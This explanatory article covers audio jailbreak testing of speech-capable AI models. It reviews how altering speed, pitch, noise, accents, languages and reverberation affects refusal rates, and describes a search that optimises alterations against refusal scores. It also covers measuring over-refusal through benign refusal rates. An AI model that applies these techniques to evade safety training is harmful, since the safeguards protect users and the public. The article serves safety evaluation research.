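# Testing speech-capable AI models with altered audio, and scoring what they say back

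## How speech-capable models take in and produce sound

A speech-capable model is a language model that takes audio as input, and some of these models also answer in audio. People use them on customer-service lines and in apps such as ChatGPT, whose voice and dictation features drew more than 150 million people a week by July 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). Developers use safety training to make the models refuse certain requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request it should have refused. The speed, pitch, accent or background noise of a spoken request can change while its words stay the same, whereas a written request has little to alter except wording and spelling.

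A tester might record a harmless request, such as "How do I get candle wax off a wooden table?", then make a faster copy and a copy with café chatter behind it, and have an actor read it angrily. If the model gives cleaning tips for the plain recording and refuses the angry one, the altered sound may have changed its behaviour. But the model may also have got a word wrong, or the refusal may be chance, since these models pick their words partly at random and can answer one recording differently on two tries. The answers are also hard to score because they come back as sound, and "I can help with that" differs from "I can't help with that" by one faint consonant. A serious test produces thousands of answers, so software usually has to decide how to classify each one.

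Both questions depend on what happens to sound inside the system under test.

### Sound as numbers

Sound is a rapid variation in air pressure. A microphone turns it into a waveform, a curve of pressure against time, which a computer stores as a list of measurements. The sampling rate is the number of measurements per second. Speech models commonly use 16,000 per second (16 kHz), which preserves frequencies up to half that rate. This is enough for intelligible speech, though it dulls the hiss of an "s". The rate varies between services, and OpenAI's *Client Secrets*, a reference page for its voice interface, lists 24 kHz as the only rate for raw audio.

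A spectrogram shows sound with time on the horizontal axis and frequency on the vertical axis. Software makes one by cutting the waveform into short overlapping windows and measuring the energy at each frequency in each window. Most speech models use a log-Mel spectrogram, which groups the frequencies into bands and takes the logarithm of the energy in each band. The bands are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, roughly as in human hearing.

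Decibels express the ratio of two powers on a logarithmic scale, 10 log₁₀(P₁/P₂). Ten decibels means ten times the power, 20 dB means a hundred times, and 3 dB means about double. Testers mostly use decibels to give the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the power of the speech relative to the background. The café chatter is faint at 20 dB and as powerful as the question about the wax at 0 dB.

### A chain of recogniser, text model and synthesiser

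The oldest design runs three separate systems in sequence. A speech recogniser transcribes the user's speech, a text model produces a reply, and a speech synthesiser turns the reply into audio. OpenAI built the original ChatGPT Voice this way.

In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained Whisper, the speech recogniser used throughout this field, on 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet. Whisper resamples all audio to 16 kHz and processes it in 30-second segments. It computes an 80-channel log-Mel spectrogram from 25-millisecond windows that start 10 milliseconds apart. An encoder network turns the spectrogram into a sequence of vectors, and a decoder network uses them to predict the transcript one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The usual score for a recogniser is its word error rate, the number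 of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken.

In a chain, only the transcript passes from the recogniser to the language model. The speaker's anger, age and accent, and any café noise in the background, are lost unless they change the words the recogniser produces. Punctuation may preserve a little of this information, because Radford and colleagues trained Whisper on transcripts that kept question marks and exclamation marks. But if the plain and angry copies produce identical transcripts, the language model receives identical input, and any difference between its answers is chance. This makes a chain the easiest design to diagnose, since the tester can read exactly what the language model received. The synthesiser also works only from text, so the tone it gives the reply doesn't reflect how the question sounded.

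*On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (Arora, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, calls chains of separate systems a strong baseline for many tasks. It criticizes them because errors compound from one stage to the next, running several systems in series takes time, and the words alone often cannot reveal sarcasm.

### An audio encoder feeding a language model

The next design keeps an encoder of Whisper's kind, drops the decoder, and connects the encoder's vectors directly to a language model. In the notation of Arora and colleagues, the model generates each text token t′ as

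$$t' = \mathrm{Seq}\big(\mathrm{Adp}^{\mathrm{sp}}(\mathrm{Enc}^{\mathrm{sp}}(X^{\mathrm{sp}})),\ \mathrm{Adp}^{\mathrm{txt}}(X^{\mathrm{txt}})\big)$$

Here X^sp is the waveform, X^txt is the written prompt plus the answer so far, Enc is the encoder, Adp is the adapter and Seq is the language model. A language model operates on vectors, and for text it looks up one vector per token in a table. The adapter converts the encoder's output to vectors of the same dimension, often shortening the sequence as well, so that the audio and the written prompt can go into the model as one sequence. *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate* (2025) describes the results as tokens resembling the language model's own embeddings (the vectors in its table). These tokens need not match any word in the vocabulary, which is how they can carry information about sounds other than words.

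If the candle-wax question lasts four seconds, it starts as 64,000 measurements, which become a spectrogram with 400 columns of 80 values. *Au-M-ol* (2026), on a medical speech model with the same front end, gives 3,000 columns for a full 30-second segment. Whisper's encoder halves the question's 400 columns to 200 vectors. The model in *Qwen-Audio* (2023) then merges neighbouring pairs, which leaves 100 vectors of 40 milliseconds each. Its successor, described in the *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report* by Chu, Xu and colleagues (2024), keeps that rate but starts from 128 values per column. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes a new encoder that produces one vector per 160 milliseconds, so the whole question becomes 25 vectors. Each vector holds many numbers, so a low rate does not by itself mean that the tone is lost, but it leaves fewer vectors to record quick changes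 in pitch or timing.

Much of the information in the sound still reaches the model. In an example from Chu and colleagues, a clip opens with the sound of typing, the user then asks what the sound is, and the intended answer is a keyboard. A chain of separate models could answer correctly only if the speech recogniser's transcript mentioned the typing.

It is less clear whether the language model uses what reaches it. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compared speech-capable models with chains that feed Whisper's transcripts to the same underlying language model. Ultravox agreed almost perfectly with its matching chain when sorting news by topic, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.93. Qwen2-Audio agreed less with its chain, with kappas of 0.54 to 0.85 on the tasks where a transcript suffices. In both models, linear predictors could recover loudness, and less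 accurately pitch, from the internal states up to the last layer. Yet when Billa erased the directions in those states that carry pitch and loudness, Ultravox's accuracy at recognising emotion in natural speech fell only from 40.8% to 37.7%. Qwen2-Audio's fell from 43.5% to 25.5%, which would suggest that it uses the voice, except that erasing a larger set of random directions lowered its accuracy to 19.1%. Billa urges caution about the emotion figures. Erasing the directions that predict text reduced both models' accuracy to roughly zero on every task.

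Noise had a clearer effect. With a babble of voices at 0 dB, the stronger Whisper chain lost between 0.5 and 4.2 percentage points across the tasks, while the speech-capable models lost 3.9 to 12.7 on sentiment and common-sense questions. The models Billa tested are small or now old, and none of his tasks involves a refusal. Still, his results are a reason not to assume that an angry voice affects a model's answer just because the anger can be detected inside the model.

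### A model that generates speech itself

To generate spoken answers, a speech-to-speech model needs a set of tokens that represent sound. Arora and colleagues distinguish phonetic tokens, which follow the sounds of the language and discard much of the speaker's identity, from audio codec tokens, which come from networks built to compress audio and preserve the voice and its acoustic detail. A speech decoder turns either kind back into a waveform. Both kinds can also represent the input, and the choice between them then affects which changes to the audio reach the model. Some systems also merge runs of identical tokens to save space, which discards the length of each sound, so a change of speed alone might barely register in such a model.

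Most current designs generate text along with speech, because language models learn far more from text than from the available recordings. In Qwen3.5-Omni, a component called the Thinker generates the text, and another called the Talker turns that text and the Thinker's internal representations into speech. Tone in the input audio can therefore affect how the reply sounds. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* describes a Talker that adjusts loudness and emotion to the conversation.

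The arrangement also allows the speech to differ from the text. For example, the text might tell the user to leave the wax for 15 minutes while the voice says fifty. The same report lists skipped words, wrong pronunciations and ambiguous numbers among the faults of streaming speech generation, and proposes better alignment of text and speech tokens as a partial fix. *MiniMind-O Technical Report* (2026), on a small open model that runs eight streams of audio codes beside one stream of text, says mismatches can arise at numerals, rare names and longer clauses.

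OpenAI's GPT-Live, released in July 2026, is full-duplex, meaning that it processes incoming sound continuously while it speaks. In October, kv.by's *OpenAI представила ИИ-модель GPT-Live-1.1* reported that version 1.1 had replaced the first version in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), the voice model can delegate reasoning to a text model such as GPT-6 Astra, and the sample code there passes the conversation along as a written prompt. Delegated questions therefore seem to face the same bottleneck as in the old chain, because an angry voice could influence the text model's part of the answer only if the voice model put the anger into words.

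### Voice activity detection

A filter between the microphone and the model often picks out which stretches of audio count as speech. Together AI's *Voice Activity Detection* describes a common form, in which a small dedicated model gives each short frame a probability of being speech. Frames above a threshold pass, and the software groups them into segments separated by silence. OpenAI's *Voice activity detection (VAD)* says the feature is on by default in speech-to-speech sessions of its Realtime interface. The standard mode relies on loudness and silence, and an alternative uses the user's words to estimate whether they have finished.

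The speech detector can spoil a test without anyone noticing. If the altered recording opens with ten seconds of rain, the detector may discard nearly all of it and pass on only the speech and a short stretch of audio before it. Rain that overlaps the words still gets through. Slowing a recording lengthens its pauses, and a long enough pause ends the turn, so the model answers "How do I get candle wax" without receiving the part about the table. OpenAI acknowledges that in its earlier voice mode, a brief pause or background noise could be mistaken for the end of a turn. If a developer has switched on optional noise reduction, it processes the audio before the detector and the model receive it.

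Testers can turn these features off in the Realtime interface, and a report of results should state the settings. Uberti and Malkani explain in *Continuous voice interaction with GPT‑Live* that their team removed the turn detector from GPT‑Live's audio path, so there is no such switch there.

### Two outputs to score

Qwen2-Audio answers only in text, so a tester can score only text. OpenAI's Realtime interface returns audio and a transcript of it by default, and a tester can score either. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) got both text and synthesised speech from GPT-4o's version of this interface and classified the text. Scoring the text takes less work and avoids speech-recognition errors, but it misses anything conveyed only by the voice and any mismatch between the text and the speech a user would have heard.

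In the Realtime interface, a separate speech recognition model transcribes the user's words, and OpenAI warns that this transcript may diverge from the voice model's interpretation. A tester therefore can't tell from the transcript whether the voice model recognized "wax" in the fast copy of the question.

GPT-Live's safeguards can steer an answer or end the conversation while the model is speaking, so a recording may begin as an answer and finish as a refusal, or stop partway through.

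### Rates and levels of access

Once each answer has a verdict, two rates summarise a test. Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, define them formally. For n harmful requests, with x̃ᵢ the altered version of request i and M the model,

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} E\big(\tilde{x}_i, M(\tilde{x}_i)\big)$$

where E is an evaluator that returns 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 otherwise. The benign refusal rate is the corresponding average over harmless requests, with a 1 for each refusal. The formulas are trivial apart from E, and most of the difficulty of scoring lies there.

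Attack success rate and benign refusal rate (the share of harmless requests a model refuses) should be read together, because a model that refused everything would have a perfect attack success rate of zero but be useless. Feng and colleagues tested ten open models and found that, without any defence, attacks succeeded 24.5% of the time on average, and the benign refusal rate was 17.1%. Adding a defensive system prompt (standing instructions to the model) cut the attack success rate to 6.4% but raised the benign refusal rate to 46.1%.

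The abbreviation "ASR" is easy to misread in this literature. Feng and colleagues use it for attack success rate, while Billa, like most speech researchers, uses it for automatic speech recognition. A high ASR score may therefore mean that attacks often succeed or that a transcript is good, and a paper on audio jailbreaks may well need both meanings.

Results also depend on how much of the model the tester can see. With black-box access, the tester can only send inputs and read outputs. The method of Hughes and colleagues needs neither the model's token probabilities nor its gradients, which indicate how a small change in the input would shift the output. With white-box access, the tester has the model's weights and can compute its gradients, so a program can work out which change to the waveform would have the most effect. Feng and colleagues also use "gray-box" for an intermediate case,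 an attack at the encoder level. This case may be more common than it seems, because Whisper's weights are public and the encoders of both Qwen2-Audio and the model in *Voxtral* (2025) began as Whisper's.

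## Recording test requests and altering the signal

Every altered clip begins as a clean recording of the request, so a tester first has to decide whether a person or a speech synthesiser should read it.

Recording people is slow, and recording harmful requests also exposes the speakers. For *RedVox*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026) had 52 researchers from seven European institutions read harmful requests aloud. Only 26 of them agreed to publication, which cut the set from 6,118 entries to 3,414. In a questionnaire afterwards, participants raised the fear that someone might hear the harmful words out of context and recognise their voice.

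A synthesiser costs almost nothing per sentence and can read a hundred requests in the same voice at the same pace, but it sounds less natural than a human speaker. For *MultiVox* (2025), ten expert annotators rated the naturalness of 100 spoken questions on a five-point scale. Professional actors scored 4.5, the commercial synthesiser ElevenLabs 3.3 and the open one CosyVoice 2.1. Those questions depended on emotion and similar cues, so the gap is probably smaller for questions asked in a neutral tone.

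Two small comparisons suggest that using a synthetic voice instead of a human one seldom changes the conclusion. In *Hearing is Believing?* (2026), three people and a synthesiser read the same 100 school mathematics problems. A small audio version of GPT-4o had a baseline score of 95% with the synthetic voice and 95% to 97% with the human voices. Qwen2-Audio scored 47% with the synthetic voice and 47% to 51% with the human ones. *Now You Hear Me* (2026) is more relevant because it used harmful requests. When people re-recorded 20 of them, a stylised delivery still drew more unsafe answers than plain speech or text, though the rates were slightly lower than with synthetic speech. Each request accounts for five percentage points, so this check could only have detected a large difference. A synthetic voice seems good enough for comparing two versions of one clip, but it gives weaker evidence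 of how models respond to callers who hesitate, mumble or use bad microphones.

Synthesisers also misread text. *VoiceAssistant-Eval* (2025) rewrote "$31,000" as words before synthesis, regenerated each clip until an automatic quality score passed 3.8, and kept the version that Whisper transcribed with the fewest errors. The last step also favours clips that suit Whisper's encoder, which several of the models that testers study contain.

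### Text, plain audio and a harmless twin

*Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) defines safety as handling harmful requests correctly "independent of acoustic realization". Testing this requires the same request as text, as an unaltered recording and as an altered recording. The text version shows how the model behaves without sound, and the unaltered recording adds the effect of speech itself. Only a comparison of the two recordings measures the effect of the alteration.

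Attack success rates can differ widely between text and plain audio, in either direction. *Audio Jailbreak* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) turned 1,495 written jailbreak prompts into speech and counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. By that count, attacks on OpenAI's small audio model succeeded 31.7% of the time as text and 19.0% as speech. For LLaMA-Omni, an open model, the rate was 67.7% for the underlying text model and 85.2% with speech. Anyone who compared altered audio only with text would wrongly attribute differences of this size to the alteration.

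Tests that use only unaltered audio also give limited evidence of a model's safety. *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026) reports that a new open speech-to-speech model refused all 520 harmful requests spoken in a Google synthetic voice. The developers had included spoken safety examples in its training, and the test used direct requests in unaltered audio.

The harmless twin is a request of similar length and vocabulary that any model should answer, read in the same voice and altered in the same way. Refusals of these twins give a benign refusal rate for each alteration. If, at 1.5 times normal speed, a model refuses most harmful requests but also refuses to explain how to get candle wax off a table, the fast speech has made it cautious or confused in general. Song and colleagues saw something similar in SALMONN, an open model that rarely complied with their harmful prompts but also often failed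 to help with harmless ones.

### Speed and pitch

The simplest way to speed up a recording is to play its samples faster. For a speed factor β,

$$y(t) = x(\beta t), \qquad T' = T/\beta$$

so 6 seconds of speech at 1.5x last 4 seconds, or 64,000 measurements instead of 96,000 at 16 kHz. Every frequency in the clip rises by the same factor. Musicians and audio engineers measure such changes in cents, hundredths of a semitone, and 1,200 × log₂(1.5) comes to about 702 cents. A voice at 200 Hz moves to 300 Hz. Anything above 5.3 kHz moves past the 8 kHz limit of a 16 kHz recording and disappears.

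Time-stretching speeds up the clip without changing its pitch. A program called a phase vocoder cuts the sound into short overlapping windows, spaces them more closely, and adjusts the phase of each frequency so that the waves still join up. The clip again lasts 4 seconds, but the voice stays at 200 Hz. "Speed 1.5x" can mean either operation, so a report of results should state which was used. *Jailbreak-AudioBench* (Cheng, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula for plain resampling but uses a tempo function that preserves pitch.

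With both methods the model has less sound to work with: Qwen2-Audio gets 100 vectors instead of 150 for the same words.

A change in pitch of c cents multiplies every frequency by

$$r = 2^{c/1200}$$

A shift of +300 cents multiplies the pitch by 1.189, so 200 Hz becomes about 238 Hz. To keep the duration fixed, software can first stretch a 6-second clip to 7.1 seconds without altering the pitch, then play it 1.189 times faster. A basic shift like this also raises the resonances of the speaker's throat and mouth, so the voice sounds more like a smaller person than the same person speaking in a higher voice.

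Cheng and colleagues shift the pitch of whole clips up or down by 4 or 8 semitones. Their "intonation" edit divides a clip into equal segments and raises each one further than the last, for example by 0, 2, 4 and 6 semitones. Because the pitch climbs in steps instead of gliding as it does in natural speech, a model's reaction to this edit may be a poor guide to its reaction to a person asking a question.

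### Volume and clipping

Changing the volume multiplies every sample by a constant, y(t) = k·x(t). Doubling every sample quadruples the power, which adds 6 dB. In a log-Mel spectrogram, a uniform gain adds nearly the same constant to every value, so the pattern the encoder receives hardly changes.

Clipping changes the shape of the wave. A 16-bit file can store values from −32,768 to 32,767. If a peak of 12,000 is multiplied by five, the result should be 60,000, but the file stores 32,767 and the top of the wave goes flat. This flattening adds frequencies that were not in the original speech. Hughes and colleagues tested multipliers from 0.01 to 100. At 100, every sample beyond about ±327 clips, which in a normal recording is most of the speech.

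Cheng and colleagues' "emphasis" edit multiplies the amplitude of only part of the clip, typically the first second, by 2, 5 or 10. Unlike a uniform gain, this changes how loud that part is relative to the rest of the request.

### Background sound at a chosen level

To add noise n to speech x, a program scales the noise by a gain g and sums the two, y(t) = x(t) + g·n(t). The tester picks a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels and solves for the gain:

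$$g = \sqrt{\frac{P_x}{P_n \cdot 10^{\mathrm{SNR}/10}}}$$

P is the average of the squared samples. With a speech power of 0.01, a noise power of 0.04 and a target of 10 dB, g is √(0.01 / 0.4), or 0.158. The scaled noise then has a power of 0.158² × 0.04 = 0.001, a tenth of the speech power, which matches the 10 dB target.

Pauses distort the calculated signal-to-noise ratio. If half of a recording is silence, its average power is half the power of the speech, so a nominal ratio of 10 dB is really 13 dB while the person is speaking. Measuring speech power only where there is speech fixes this.

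Papers often misstate the sign or unit of the signal-to-noise ratio. Hughes and colleagues write that the background and the request play at the same volume at "SNR = 1". That is true of a plain ratio, but their plots use decibels, where equal power is 0. In another passage they describe −10 dB as inaudible noise and 30 dB as noise that dominates, which is backwards and contradicts their own account of the sweeps. Cheng and colleagues state a ratio of −30 dB, which literally means noise with a thousand times the power of the speech. No model could have made out the request through that much noise. Yet the attack success rate of one model, BLSP, stayed within a point of its 47.5% baseline on their more openly harmful questions with all three of their noises. They probably mean noise 30 dB below the speech, which a listener would barely notice.

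### Rooms and telephone lines

A room adds thousands of faint, delayed copies of a sound. An engineer can capture them all by recording a very short burst, such as a clap, which gives the room impulse response h. Convolution then places the speech in that room:

$$y[t] = \sum_k h[k]\, x[t-k]$$

If h contained only the direct sound and one echo at half the amplitude after 50 milliseconds, the sum at 16 kHz would be x[t] + 0.5·x[t − 800]. Real responses have a long tail, usually measured by RT60, the time the sound takes to fall by 60 dB. With an RT60 of 0.5 seconds, a vowel has dropped by only 12 dB after 0.1 seconds, so it still overlaps the next consonant. *Back to Basics* (2026), a study of speech recognition for voice agents, uses reverberation times of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6 seconds.

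Convolution lengthens a clip and changes its loudness. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) describes trimming the result to the original length and rescaling it to the original power, so that neither length nor loudness can explain a change in the model's output.

For telephone quality, a program resamples the clip to 8 kHz, passes it through a telephone codec and resamples it to the rate the model expects. The first step removes everything above 4 kHz, and the last one can't bring it back. G.711 μ-law, a common codec, stores each sample in 8 bits after compressing its size x, measured as a fraction of the maximum:

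$$F(x) = \frac{\ln(1 + 255x)}{\ln 256}$$

A quiet sample at 1% of the maximum lands at 23% of the scale, so faint sounds keep more detail than loud ones.

### The order of operations

Applying the same alterations in a different order produces a different recording. If café chatter is added before raising the pitch of the recording, the chatter rises in pitch too. Reverberation affects the chatter only if it is applied after the chatter is added, which makes the chatter and the speaker sound as if they are in the same room. To imitate a phone call from a kitchen, testers have to apply the codec last, because a real telephone line carries the voice, the room's reverberation and the noise together.

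The power of multiple background sounds also adds up. If a tester mixes in a second voice 10 dB below the speech, and then traffic 10 dB below the resulting mix, the total background has 0.21 times the power of the original speech, a speech-to-background ratio of 6.8 dB. When Hughes and colleagues combine changes, they always apply speed, pitch, background speech, noise, volume and music in that order, and they did not test other orders.

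### Checking that the request survives

Altering the audio can make a model look safe when it has only failed to understand the request. If noise turns a harmful question into something about gardening, the model gives harmless gardening advice, and a judge that scores only harm passes the answer. Savoldi and colleagues use a separate label, "safe by accident", for answers that are harmless only because the model misunderstood. In their tests with undistorted speech, OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2 was the safest of eight models overall, but 9.9% of its answers still fell under that label.

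Scoring by refusal phrases produces the opposite error. The gardening advice contains no "Sorry, I can't", so the attack counts as a success. A misunderstanding can lower or raise the measured success rate, depending on the scorer, so testers need to check the audio itself.

Human listeners are the best check but also the most expensive. *SpeechJBB* (2026) inserted meaningless words around the sensitive terms in its clips and had native speakers check that a listener could still recover the intent. Song and colleagues used listeners to calibrate an automatic check. Three students rated 150 increasingly distorted clips from 0 to 10, and most clips scored below 4 after 13 rounds of added distortion. The researchers then used Whisper to transcribe all the prompts before and after 13 rounds, and set the average similarity between the paired transcripts, 0.638, as the minimum for an altered clip.

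This minimum is lenient, since listeners had already lost most of the content by that point. Song and colleagues stopped at 10 rounds for that reason and say they also checked all altered clips by hand. When only the speed changed, similarity fell sharply below about 0.6x and above 1.2x. Many people follow podcasts at 1.5x without trouble, so the upper limit may reflect Whisper and the similarity score more than human hearing. With these limits, both speeds in *Jailbreak-AudioBench*, 0.5x and 1.5x, would fail the check in *Audio Jailbreak*.

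The tester can also use a recogniser alone, transcribing the altered clip and computing the word error rate against the script. "How do I get candle wax off a wooden table" has ten words, so one wrong word gives an error rate of 10%, whether the recogniser replaced "a" with "the" or "wax" with "tax". Only the second error ruins the request, so the tester should check the key words separately. Recognisers also use context to predict words, so they may restore a word that the recording no longer contains.

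A third option, the short-time objective intelligibility index (STOI), needs no transcript. It compares the altered clip with the clean one in 15 frequency bands, over stretches of roughly 0.4 seconds, and measures how closely the rise and fall of energy match:

$$\mathrm{STOI} = \frac{1}{JM}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \rho\,(x_{j,m},\, y_{j,m})$$

Here ρ is the correlation between the clean and altered energy patterns in band j and stretch m, after scaling and limiting the altered one. A score near 1 means the patterns nearly coincide. STOI suits noise, clipping and codecs. It doesn't work for speed changes, because a 4-second clip doesn't line up with a 6-second one. A pitch shift moves energy between bands, which can lower the score even when the speech is clear. Because the score is an average over the whole clip, losing a single consonant barely changes it.

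If a tester drops unintelligible requests and computes the rate on the rest, the alteration determines which requests remain. For example, if café noise drowns out the long requests but not the short ones, the noisy rate covers only short requests, while the clean rate covers both kinds. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), which deals with translated text prompts, uses this kind of restriction only as a check on the main result. Keeping only the understood prompts changed one of its estimated effects from 5.3 to 4.6 points in Spanish and from 5.3 to 6.0 in Chinese. It is cleaner to remove clips that fail a listening test before any model receives them, as in *Back to Basics*, provided the tester drops the same requests from every condition.

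### Sweeps of one change at a time

Hughes and colleagues carried out the most detailed sweeps. They took 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, synthesised them in one American female voice from ElevenLabs, and varied one property of the audio at a time. They tested Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro, the open model DiVA, and GPT-4o's audio version, though rate limits restricted the GPT-4o results to 74 of the requests. A text-only GPT-4o judged the answers.

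No single change raised the attack success rate on the plain requests by more than about 5 percentage points. The rate fell close to zero on every model above 3x speed, most likely because the words were hard to make out. Speeds between 1x and 2x worked best on Gemini Flash and DiVA, while Gemini Pro gave somewhat more unsafe answers to slow speech. Changes to pitch and volume showed no clear pattern, and reverberation had almost no effect. Background speech rarely helped an attack. Noise and music worked best at signal-to-noise ratios above 0 dB, where the request is louder than the added sound.

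Five percentage points of 159 requests is eight requests. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers 5% of the time however the audio is altered. Repeated runs over 159 requests would then vary with a standard deviation of up to 1.7 points, and the best of forty runs would typically be three or four points above the average. A good part of the reported gains could therefore be luck. The sweeps are better evidence that these models were robust to single changes than they are for any ranking of the changes. Hughes and colleagues then tried random combinations of changes, which had much larger effects.

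The other two test sets differ from these sweeps in almost every choice:

| | Hughes and colleagues (sweeps) | Cheng and colleagues | Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 159 (74 for GPT-4o) | 4,700 | 1,495, already written as jailbreaks |
| Voice | One ElevenLabs voice | Google synthesiser | 118 Google voices, four accents |
| Speed | 0.25x to 4x | 0.5x and 1.5x | Roughly 0.6x to 1.2x |
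| Pitch | −1,000 to +1,000 cents | ±400 and ±800 cents, stepped rises | Limited by the similarity check |
| Volume | 0.01x to 100x | 2x, 5x and 10x, usually on the first second | Uniform gain, limited by the similarity check |
| Background | Speech, noise, music, −25 to 25 dB | Crowd, machine and white noise, one level | Rain, crying, horn, music |
| Other changes | Reverberation, accent, emotion | Accent, emotion | Short cuts, fades, inaudible tones |
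| An attack succeeds if | GPT-4o judges the answer harmful | Llama Guard 3 flags the answer and it exceeds 50 words | The answer has no refusal phrase |

### Larger effects on open models

Cheng and colleagues found far bigger changes on some open models. On the 2,497 more openly harmful questions, the smaller version of SALMONN had an attack success rate of 31.4% with unaltered audio. Amplifying the opening of the audio tenfold raised that rate by 21.4 points, while the mildest stepped rise in pitch lowered it by 27.6. The larger version started at 31.3%, and machine noise raised its rate by 28.6 points. With this many questions, chance accounts for a point or two at most. Qwen2-Audio's rate of 16.8% changed little, with most edits lowering it by a few points. GPT-4o's audio version started at 0.7% on a smaller set, and no edit added more than 1.7 points, or about four requests.

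The rises in SALMONN's success rate are better evidence than the falls. An answer counted as a success only if it was long and a safety classifier flagged it, and a confused model seldom produces such an answer by accident. A fall of 27.6 points may only mean that SALMONN was confused, and the study has no matching harmless requests to rule that out.

To look for an explanation, Cheng and colleagues projected three of the models' internal states for each clip onto a two-dimensional map in which similar states lie close together. At the audio encoder, all three models grouped clips by type of edit. In Qwen2-Audio, the groups merged in later layers, and the edited clips ended up near the originals. In SALMONN, the groups stayed apart up to the last layer. MiniCPM-o, whose attack success rate changed moderately, fell in between. This fits the idea that a robust model filters out the manner of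 speaking before it produces an answer. However, such maps can exaggerate or hide distances, and the comparison covers only three models.

There are also more mundane reasons. A model's rate can rise or fall from 31%, but it can hardly fall from 0.7%. Hughes and colleagues suggest that the models they tested were already trained well on ordinary audio changes. Small research models may have had less of this training. A commercial service may also surround its model with filters that testers can't see.

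*Audio Jailbreak* reports increases on all five models that Song and colleagues retested with altered audio, including two commercial ones, but its numbers need careful interpretation. A search program chose which changes to combine and how strongly to apply them, sent the clip to the model, scored how closely the answer resembled stock refusals, and used that score to choose its next attempt. The search therefore favored answers that didn't resemble refusals, whether they were harmful or just irrelevant.

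Song and colleagues' altered audio seems to have reduced refusals partly because the models understood less. On OpenAI's small audio model, the success rate judged by whether answers contained refusal phrases rose from 23.5% to 31.4%, while the share of answers that a GPT-4o judge considered policy violations fell from 35.0% to 24.9%. Qwen2-Audio's violations fell from 66.4% to 53.7%, and answers became less relevant on all five models. Only Gemini 2.0 Flash showed a rise in toxicity clearly larger than the variation between runs, from 3.1 to 3.4 on a five-point scale, and its violations still fell slightly. Reduced understanding fits these figures better than Song and colleagues' conclusion that small changes which preserve the meaning significantly reduce safety.

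One of the changes, which adds a tone outside human hearing (below 20 Hz or above 20 kHz), may not have reached some of the models. When a clip is converted to 16 kHz for a Whisper-type encoder, a resampler that filters out high frequencies first will remove the high tone. Without that filter, the tone shifts into the audible range.

### Voice models of 2026

These sweeps tested models that their developers have since replaced, and the closest results from 2026 measure only related things. *AOR-Bench* (2026) uses harmless requests that seem harmful. With the words and background unchanged, faster speech made Gemini 2.5 refuse more of these requests and MiMo-V2-Omni refuse fewer. If this pattern holds more widely, speed has no consistent effect across models, and each model needs its own sweep.

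Two benchmarks for telephone agents show how to test current systems with altered audio, though they measure task completion rather than safety. *τ-Voice* (2026) compares clean with realistic calls, then adds noise, accents and interruptions separately to find out which of them lowers performance. Its clean calls also go through an 8 kHz μ-law codec, so the effect of the telephone line isn't mistaken for the effect of noise. *τ-Elicitation* (2026) tests GPT-realtime-2, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and Grok Voice on 200 tasks under regular, noise-heavy and speech-heavy conditions, with the same tasks and random seed for each system. Its uncertainty estimates group the three versions of each task, because a task that is hard in a quiet room is usually hard in a noisy one too.

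## Varying the voice, the delivery and the background scene

Changing a recording's speed or adding noise doesn't change who is speaking or their mood. To learn whether a model treats an angry or elderly caller differently, a tester needs the same words in another voice, which nearly always comes from a speech synthesiser.

The tester can pick a ready-made voice, such as one trained on Kenyan English. Some synthesisers, including the open CosyVoice 2, also accept a short reference clip and read new text in that speaker's voice and mood. Others follow a written description of the delivery, such as "low pitch, steady pace, firm". *Now You Hear Me* expresses the process as

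$$a = g(x, s)$$

where x is the text, s the style, g the synthesiser and a the audio. The effect of the voice is the difference in a model's behaviour between two styles while x stays the same.

Translation and emotional rewording both break this control because they change x. Even in writing, a model might react differently to "I'm so upset, could you maybe tell me how to get candle wax off a table?" than to the plain question. In their 2026 survey, Feng and colleagues point out that translation alters the transcript, but their own random search over voices includes other languages, so we can't conclude that the voice alone made it succeed more often than a search over signal changes.

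### Accents and languages

Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2025), in *Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs*, started from AdvBench, a standard collection of 520 harmful requests. They tested five open models and used Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, to judge the answers. The "natural" accents came from voices trained on the English of six countries, including Kenya, Singapore and Australia. For the "synthetic" accents, they used voices built for other languages, such as Japanese or Arabic, to read English text. The average attack success rate was 2.5% with natural accents and 11.4% with synthetic ones.

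The English words were fixed, so wording can't explain the gap. But a Japanese synthesiser reading English is a poor substitute for a Japanese person speaking it, and may mispronounce many words. Subtracting the increases that Roh and colleagues report from their final rates gives an average of 19.3% for the Japanese voice and 2.8% for the Chinese one, which is about the same as for the natural accents. If foreign accents in general weakened safety, the Chinese voice should have weakened it too, so quirks of individual voices seem a more likely cause.

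The main language comparison is between German speech, which scored 12.3%, and English speech, which scored 2.0%. This mixes the effect of translation with any other differences between the two. Comparing speech with text in the same language keeps the words fixed. German text scored 3.9%, so speech itself added about eight points. English text scored 2.4%, slightly more than English speech.

The study's highest figures appeared only with reverberation. Adding the resonance of a guitar raised the average for natural accents to 35.4% and the figure for American English to 17.6%. Hughes and colleagues, who tested other models and used another judge, found almost no effect from reverberation. The judge may matter because a safety classifier can flag an answer that merely repeats a harmful request. *StyleBreak*, by Li, Zhou and colleagues, found that models did this with one kind of disguised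 request. For MERaLiON, one of the models in both studies, a score based on Llama Guard rated 66% of the answers as high-risk, while a classifier that checks for direct answers counted 8%.

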